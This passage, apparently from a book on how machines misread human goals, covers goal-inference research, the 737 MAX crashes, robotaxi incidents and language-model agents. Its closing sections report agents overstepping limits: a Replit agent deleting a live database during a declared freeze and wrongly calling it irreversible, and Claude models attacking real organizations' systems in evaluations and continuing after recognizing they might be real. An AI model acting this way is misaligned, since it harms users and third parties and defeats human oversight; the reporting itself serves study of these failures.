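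The proof limits assistance more than prediction. A system that only forecasts the car's path can use any of the three explanations, but one that assists the driver has to choose, because the first favors letting her overtake and the second favors holding her back. For lane changes, designers can reasonably assume that drivers are fairly competent, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems. The danger is greater when people repeat the same mistake, because noisy rationality treats mistakes as random. If a tired driver always drifts at the same kind of bend, the model may classify the drift as intentional.

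A person who knows that a machine is watching can make their goals easier for it to infer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals. The robot therefore benefits from learning the goals, and the person benefits from teaching them.

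In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that she strongly preferred them and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

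This shows why watching someone act efficiently is not always the best way to learn what that person wants. In the researchers' simulations, in which the people were also simulated, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the goal than demonstrations designed to earn the most reward. Calculating the best joint strategy assumes that the person and the robot follow a coordinated plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible in reality. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger versions of the game, including one about cooking, but described solutions for the continuous real world as still far off.

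Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their approach as an answer to Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine. Designers would build machines that converge on the right purpose instead of giving them a fixed one. They must still specify the set of purposes the machine considers, which may not include the right one.

### When the right goal is not on the list

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that learns from being pushed. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup too close to someone, and she pushes it away. The robot's model includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. The arm carries the cup lower for the rest of the task and may still be too close to her.

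As with LookOut, probabilities don't reveal that a goal is missing. The robot only compares the goals it knows, and one of them always comes out ahead. Bobu and colleagues had the robot also check whether the push was an efficient way to achieve the change it had detected. They estimated β, the same measure of reliability as in noisy rationality, from the person's effort:

β = k / [2 × (actual effort² − least effort²)]

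Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can apply force, and the least effort is the smallest effort that would have produced the same change. Suppose k is 7 and a downward push of 2 units would have been enough to lower the arm as far as the person did. If she pushed with 2.2 units, β is about 4.2, and the robot can reasonably learn from the push. If she pushed mostly sideways with 10 units, β is about 0.04. She is unlikely to have pushed that hard just to lower the arm, so the robot should learn little from the push.

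The researchers tested the measure on pushes from 12 people who were deliberately correcting the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then removed some of these features from the robot's model. β was significantly higher for pushes that corrected features the robot knew, and close to zero for the others. In a further study with people, the method reduced unintended learning. It doesn't teach the robot what the person meant, however, so the person may have to keep pushing until a designer adds distance from people to the model.

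*GUIDER* (2026) describes two later systems that apply the same idea to control. One returns control to the user when the user's actions match none of the goals it can recognize, and the other recognizes goals without a fixed list of targets. Handing back control is safer than acting on a wrong guess about the user's goal if the person is ready to take over, which the drowsy driver using Honda's lane-keeping system would not have been.

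Users may also hesitate or switch between goals. Javdani and colleagues assumed that the user had one goal throughout, but *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) notes that such behavior makes the robot's predictions fluctuate between certainty and uncertainty, so it struggles to help consistently. *GUIDER 2.0* (November 2026) presents a method that allows for goal switches. When the researchers compared its performance on individual manipulation tasks, using simulated and recorded data, they found a statistically significant difference on only one task in a two-sided test.

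## The Boeing 737 MAX and driverless cars, 2018 to 2026

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had to fight software that kept pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor on each plane. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### An anti-stall function with one sensor

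The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wings. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, explain that in steep, slow flight these engines tended to push the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Redesigning the aircraft would have meant a long, expensive certification. Boeing instead added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose automatically. It wanted to certify the MAX as another 737 and keep pilot retraining to a minimum.

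MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, but the original MCAS used only one. When the reading rose above about 17 degrees, MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that the autopilots moved at Nagoya.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. After tests revealed problems at low speeds, where control surfaces must move further to have the same effect, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force check for slow flight. According to Curran and colleagues, Boeing did not notify the FAA of this change. The version that regulators had judged to be low risk could therefore move the stabilizer only about a quarter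 as far as the final one, and it also required a high g-force.

### The arithmetic of repeated commands

On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 15 degrees too high. If the true angle was 4 degrees, which is normal in a climb, MCAS received a reading of 19. It had no other information that could have shown the reading was wrong, so it treated an ordinary climb as the beginning of a stall.

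One activation lasted up to 10 seconds. If the reading was still high, MCAS could start again 5 seconds later, and the original design didn't limit how many times this could happen. Two uncorrected activations could move the stabilizer 5 degrees in 25 seconds. In 2019 the *Seattle Times* reported that the stabilizer's whole nose-down range was just under 5 degrees.

The pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric switches on their control columns, so the outcome depended on how much they recovered each time:

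remaining tilt = number of activations × (2.5 − degrees corrected each time)

A pilot who reverses the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement after each MCAS activation can keep flying as long as he continues to do so. If he reverses only 1.5 degrees each time, the remaining degree accumulates, and the stabilizer reaches its limit after five activations. The Lion Air captain recovered the aircraft 21 times in a row and held it at about 5,250 feet for some seven minutes. He then handed control to the first officer, who could not fully counter the activations.

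Those 21 corrections were good evidence that the pilots did not want the nose down, but MCAS could not use them. The autopilots at Nagoya had likewise corrected for a pilot's push as if it were a disturbance.

### What the pilots had not been told

Before the Lion Air crash, the pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the manuals, and training did not cover it. The aircraft was also supposed to warn crews when the two vanes disagreed, but this alert did not work on about 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, and the FAA learned of it afterward.

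After the first crash, pilots received a procedure for stopping MCAS. They were to switch off the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer, and turn a cockpit wheel by hand to move it instead. The wheel takes 18 turns per degree, so undoing one full MCAS activation takes 45 turns. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabilizer kept them from turning the wheel. Their only remaining way to move the stabilizer was to switch the electric trim back on, which also let MCAS move it again.

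The second crew knew about the automation and had been told how to stop it, but by the time they stopped it, they were not strong enough to undo its effects.

### "Wrong, strong and silent"

In 2024 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods used the two crashes to describe the general danger of "wrong, strong and silent" automation. Like Wiener's literal-minded machine, it is wrong because its model of the world is inaccurate. It is strong because designers have given it a lot of authority, and silent because people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. They added that it is often hard to redirect. The MAX pilots faced all these problems at once, in a severe case of automation surprise.

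Dekker and Woods also rejected the claim that the automation on the MAX had not failed. Engineers could say this because they counted only the control software as "MCAS" and excluded the vane, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening. By that definition, the system worked perfectly, since it responded correctly to the number it received. Dekker and Woods argued that defining the system so narrowly makes automation look more reliable than it is and hides the need for people to be able to supervise it.

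Others take the narrower view that Boeing made a basic design mistake, because engineers routinely compare several sensors before letting them control anything dangerous. Boeing's revised MCAS reads both vanes and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event and cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

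The narrower view is right that comparing the vanes would have prevented both crashes, and engineers could have thought of this without a theory of joint activity. But it does not explain why the same kind of mistake keeps recurring. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it was meant to do just before touchdown, while an autopilot using the other altimeter raised the nose to stay on the approach path. The aircraft stalled and nine people died. Anyone who saw this only as an altimeter problem had no reason to look at angle-of-attack vanes.

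Dekker and Woods wanted every safety analysis of powerful automation to treat this kind of misbehavior as a major failure in its own right. That seems sensible, although a few disasters are not enough to estimate how many accidents the extra analysis would prevent. Boeing would at least have had to ask what a crew could do if MCAS activated by mistake.

### Software that decides whom to trust

Curran and colleagues thought Boeing's revision of MCAS had replaced one mistake with another. The original could overrule the pilots whenever its single sensor was wrong, and the revised version defers to the pilots even when they are wrong. The researchers designed an alternative, SA-MCAS, which chooses between the pilot and the automation based on the evidence.

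SA-MCAS estimates the angle of attack without reading the vanes directly. It makes one estimate from the geometry of the aircraft's motion through the air and another from its lift, speed and altitude, and keeps the result only if the two agree. It then compares this result with each vane and ignores any vane that differs too much. If the left vane reads 19 degrees, the right one reads 4 and both estimates are close to 4, it ignores the left vane and does not lower the nose. If the pilot has pulled the aircraft up to 20 degrees, the vanes and estimates agree, and it lowers the nose as often as necessary. If no reading is reliable, the pilots keep control.

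The researchers tested all three versions in a flight simulator, using a scripted pilot that responded after five seconds in most tests. The figures show where the aircraft became impossible to recover.

| Simulated problem | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane sticks at a false value | From 17° | No failure | No failure |
| One vane reads too high by a fixed amount | From 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
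| Pilot responds late to a false activation | After 2.8 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot pitches the aircraft up too steeply | From 51.5° | From 46.3° | From 51.5° |
| Pilot responds late to a stall at 50° of pitch | After 5.6 seconds | After 3.9 seconds | After 5.6 seconds |

The 2.8-second limit is shorter than the three seconds within which safety assessments assumed pilots would respond to a serious failure, and the four seconds that FAA handbooks describe as common. But the exact limit deserves little weight, because the scripted pilot turned the trim wheel at a fixed speed and the real Lion Air captain did far better with his switches.

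SA-MCAS has a modest advantage over Boeing's revised version, and only when a pilot pitches the nose up by about 50 degrees, several times as steep as an ordinary climb. SA-MCAS should also cope when both vanes give the same wrong reading, which the revised version cannot detect, but the tests in the table put errors into only one vane. Its estimates draw on other instruments, which can also fail. Because SA-MCAS again allows repeated activations, an error that got past all its checks could cause the same cycle that the Lion Air crew faced. Curran and colleagues proposed letting pilots switch it off.

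### Where a driverless car may drive

MCAS had to recognize only one condition, a stall, but a driverless car has to recognize whatever is on the road, with nobody at the wheel to correct it. Engineers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving within its domain and has to stop safely by itself if something fails.

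Such a domain resembles the elevator shaft, except that its boundary on a map does not physically keep anything out. An operator can exclude freeways or heavy rain, but a permitted street may still contain a fire hose or a parade.

For some of the remaining cases, companies use remote assistance. A person elsewhere usually answers a question from the car or suggests a path, and the car still does the driving.

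### Tempe, 2018

An Uber self-driving test car with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed how the car had tracked her.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
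| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | A one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |

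The car was traveling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 meters away when its radar first detected her. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 28 meters. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. Each time her label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing its most useful evidence, that she was moving steadily across the road.

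Uber's system never labeled her a pedestrian because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. The correct interpretation was missing from its model, just as goals were missing from the models in the robot arm studies.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. A rough calculation suggests that hard braking at 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 miles per hour to about 18. Even after the delay, the software braked as hard as it could only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

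All this left the operator as the last safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the sort of task Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier, and a few months before the crash it had removed the second employee who had ridden along. The car's first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay.

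### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her before stopping. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

In a recall report filed with regulators the next month, Cruise explained that the software had classified the crash as a side collision. It was programmed to respond to such collisions by pulling over out of traffic. That is often good practice, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but the rule did not account for the possibility that someone was under the car.

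An engineering firm investigating for Cruise found that a side camera had recorded the woman's lower legs the whole time, but the software did not keep track of her. The firm also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have moved off without checking. Even without seeing under the car, a driver could know to check because a person had been in front of it a moment earlier and had not reappeared.

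Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so they would stay put after a crash like this one. California had already suspended its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Stopped for the bus, then moving again

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the children are clear. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, an empty Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened its investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which says the car crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

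The car had evidently detected the bus, since it had stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of what went wrong. Waymo's cars have a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and moved off to let it through.

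It is reasonable to require a car to stop for a school bus and not to obstruct one. But a bus driver who extends the stop arm wants other traffic to stay still, and the new software got that intention wrong. The usual problem is that a machine knows too little about human goals, but here Waymo's cars would have done better with no estimate of the driver's goal.

Waymo corrected the order of priority with an update that reached every affected car between November 5 and 17, 2025. In December, it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to illegally passing school buses and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations and wanted the cars off the road at certain times. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school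 bus passing* (2025) that Waymo decided to keep its cars running because it believed the update was enough.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

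Under Horvitz's rule, it made sense to ask the question, since the software was uncertain and a mistake could have been terrible. But under that rule, asking is highly valuable only if the person who answers knows better than the machine. Here the car had already correctly stopped, and the worker's answer made things worse. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker got it wrong. A safer design could have kept the car still until the stop arms folded back, whatever the answer, or required a second opinion before the car passed anything that might be a school bus.

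In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The query, still open in December, will examine what caused the incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging if it reflects a change in how the cars behave, but police do not cite every violation.

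### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Remote assistance can also fail when the people answering make no mistakes. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

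An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 15 a minute, each request gets an answer almost immediately. If a blackout raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. The company may have enough staff for normal days and still be overwhelmed in a blackout, because all the cars become uncertain at the same time.

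Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. This is a good default for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopping at busy intersections make an emergency worse.

The cars detected the dark signals correctly but had no information that the whole district had lost power, which made dark signals normal there. Waymo's main change was to send its fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross with less hesitation. This is a simple and sensible repair, similar to the office message that would have told Mozer's heating controller he was working late, but it covers only power failures. The following July, stalled Waymo cars added to gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks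 tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

### Emergency scenes and closed roads

Police officers and firefighters change the rules of a street on the spot, for example by waving traffic through a red light or closing a lane with a parked engine and a hose. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. The problem has continued. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. As part of its response, Waymo had taught more than 25,000 emergency responders how to deal with its cars by the end of 2025. The training helps, but it also gives responders another machine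 to manage during an emergency. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards that would put more of the burden on the companies.

Driverless cars can miss the meaning of a traffic break, in which police slow a freeway by driving ahead of the traffic and holding it back, often by weaving across the lanes. A human driver understands that nobody may pass, but a system using only speed and position would classify the patrol car as a slow vehicle with space beside it. In the fall of 2026, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were conducting a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

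Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because, according to NHTSA, a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone "and continue driving at speed." It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. On November 5 that year, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions near the construction site.

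Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too. In California, it had now halted freeway rides over safety twice in 2026, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Floods led to a similar repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they could not safely cross. As an interim measure, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

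Shrinking the operational design domain in this way is the most dependable remedy in these cases, because the car only has to stay away from certain conditions and does not have to understand anything new. It also makes the service less useful, and it works only for conditions that somebody can identify beforehand. Waymo can therefore keep all its cars off the freeway but not away from every fire. It could have kept them away from school buses by not driving at school times, but this was the one measure it declined to take.

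### Fewer crashes, and still in the way

In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

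The researchers worked for Waymo, but companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because such crashes are rare. The comparison covered only surface streets, so it does not show whether the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. It also ended before the events of late 2025 and 2026, including a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA is investigating that collision. Even so, the differences are large enough that a Waymo car is probably less dangerous than the average driver to someone crossing an ordinary street.

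Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still fail around buses and in blackouts, because the rate counts only collisions per mile. Much of a car's safety comes from watching in all directions, keeping to the speed limit and never looking at a phone. Machines do these things well, and they help prevent collisions on every trip. Coordination with a police officer or a bus driver matters on only a few trips, and a failure there usually doesn't cause a collision. A car that blocks a fire engine for four minutes adds nothing to the crash rate, although the delay could kill someone in a burning house.

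Driverless cars also differ from human drivers in how widely a single mistake spreads. One person's misjudgment of a school bus affects only that person's driving, but one software release caused about 3,000 cars to make the same misjudgment. The repair also went to all of the cars and took 12 days, which is faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 drivers. An average over millions of miles doesn't show either the shared error or the speed of the repair.

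A fairer test of coordination would compare failures per encounter for driverless cars and human drivers. Human drivers might do poorly on it. On January 12, a Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed a school bus in Austin while its stop arms were out. The cameras on the bus recorded all six, so school districts could make this comparison. It can't be made from NHTSA's public filing, because the total number of Waymo incidents is redacted.

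## Language-model assistants and agents, 2023 to 2026

Waymo had to update its cars' software to correct how they responded to school buses, but people can correct a language-model assistant by typing a sentence. These assistants, of which ChatGPT is the best known, learn from enormous amounts of text and can respond to requests and explanations that no programmer anticipated.

Many assistants can also act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as working in a loop. The language model proposes a command, a file change or a call to another program. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the proposal and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step.

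Suppose a manager asks such an agent to delete the old customer database.

| What the agent has | What it often lacks |
|---|---|
| The request | The unstated aim, which is to save money without losing anything the auditors need |
| Files, including two databases from last year | An earlier decision to keep one of them |
| Tool outputs, such as the size and date of each database | A local rule against deleting customer records at the end of a quarter |
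| General knowledge of how to delete a database | Whether anyone can undo the deletion, and whether the manager may authorize it |

A new employee might lack the same facts but would probably suspect that some of them mattered. Suchman's photocopier could not detect most of what its users said and did, but an agent can search messages and documents for a missing fact or ask the manager. Researchers have therefore studied whether agents recognize that a fact is missing and what they do about it.

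### Assistants that seldom ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, searched conversation logs for the moves people use to establish common ground. Two sets of logs came from people using OpenAI's models, and in a third, a person played the assistant. A language model labeled each turn, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns, while users did so in 6 percent of theirs. In 45 percent of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. Such answers can cover several interpretations of a request without establishing which one the user meant.

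The threefold difference compares assistants with their users, who have a different role in the conversation. People who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 percent of turns. Users' corrections and rewordings are better evidence of trouble. Users had to correct or reword their requests in about 23 percent of turns with a language model and 7 percent with a person, although the tasks also differed. In one set of logs, the chance of a correction rose from 12 percent at the start to 30 percent right after an earlier correction.

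The researchers also built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, most of which called for a question. The models they tried averaged 23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and 2 percent when one was. A small Llama model reached 54 percent with help from a program that predicted from the opening request whether the user would run into trouble. But the researchers had used the same kind of program to choose the test requests, so the program may do less well on other requests.

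### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how 15 models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready, then adds at most one detail per message. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting may say three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

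Across six kinds of task, language models performed 39 percent worse on average when they received instructions in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93 percent of the time from complete instructions but 46 percent of the time from pieces. Splitting the instructions had not removed anything important, because models that received all the pieces in one message did about 95 percent as well as with the original instructions.

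The models' best attempts were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied on their own faulty answers. These problems began with missing information but continued after the models had everything they needed.

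The simulated users revealed one detail at a time, which is harder for a model than most real conversations. However, the two models given further tests also became unreliable when instructions came in just two pieces. The simulated users were in some ways easier to work with than real ones, because they stayed on topic and eventually supplied every detail.

Later work suggests that a model's own earlier messages are part of the problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing them restored some of the lost performance on math problems. When they were kept, a detail the model had invented could persist for several turns and lead to a wrong answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, had more success training models to keep a short running memory instead of relying on the whole conversation, which substantially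 reduced the loss in performance.

Newer models still do worse when requests arrive in pieces. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did, and the models that did best with complete instructions did not necessarily decline the least. Letting a model look up documents does not eliminate the decline either, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026).

### Agents that guess

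A user can reject a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on a wrong guess before the user sees it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove much of the detail from descriptions of 500 real software problems. Some agents worked from the shortened descriptions alone, while others also had to question a simulated user who had the full version. Asking questions improved results by up to 74 percent. Agents that asked still did worse than they did with the full descriptions, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 89 percent of that performance and Llama 3.1 reaching 54 percent.

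The agents did much worse at deciding when to ask. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the shortened descriptions. Stressing that questions were critical to success reduced this to 18 percent, and the model asked needlessly about only 3 percent of the complete descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder, a model of similar programming ability, asked no questions under any of the three sets of instructions. The Claude Sonnet models also asked better questions, because they searched the code first and asked about what they could not find.

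Guessing is riskier when the job is to delete or change something. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 jobs, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release, and varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, its target and its possible consequences. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of runs. Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant should need more confidence to act when a mistake would do more harm, but these agents were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake could affect shared or live systems. The researchers had turned off requests for confirmation, so the rates do not apply to closely supervised agents.

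Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of missing information in *AM-Bench*, using more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They combined five models with four harnesses and ran 48 tasks repeatedly, for a total of 20,160 runs. They use "context" to mean information such as which data source to use, and "constraints" to mean limits on what the agent may do.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both | Estimate for both if someone had answered the agents' questions |
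|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% | |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Constraints missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

When the instructions lacked a clear goal, agents usually failed to finish, which at least alerts the user. If the constraints were left out, agents finished as often as ever but broke rules that nobody had told them about. The score of zero is harsh, because an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen. Still, a user who forgets to mention a limit can't count on the agent to respect it. Answering the agents' questions would have helped little with missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about them. Nobody answered the questions in the experiment, so the last column is an estimate based on how the same agents performed with complete instructions.

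### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze," meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

The agent may have lacked some relevant facts. It told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described how to restore an earlier version. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

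However, Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reported that in screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent acknowledged that he had told it to show him all proposed changes first.

One way to tell whether an agent lacked a fact or disregarded an instruction is to ask whether supplying the fact would have changed what it did. Ji and colleagues describe the 2026 PocketOS case, in which an agent working on a company's test system deleted the company's live database and backups. Its instructions had not confined it to the test system, so stating that limit might have prevented the deletion. Lemkin, however, had already given his agent the relevant instruction, so a better description of his wishes would probably not have saved his database.

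Nobody has established publicly why the agent ignored the freeze. It wrote afterward that it had "panicked," but a model's account of its own behavior is more output from that model and may not describe the real cause. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models in exercises set on the computers of fictional companies. In four of these exercises, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked the real systems because they mistook them for simulated ones.

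Anthropic revised that explanation in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The false instruction had left the models misinformed, but they had gathered plenty of evidence that could have corrected this. Claude Mythos 5, whose behavior worried the company most, published a malicious software package in a public repository. When researchers later showed each piece of its evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognized signs of real systems in only 1 percent of its steps.

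The researchers then replayed parts of the exercise with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. At one point in the exercise, this raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model continued about as often as before. This suggests that ignorance was not the whole explanation for its behavior. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop the original plan, but in 22 percent of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

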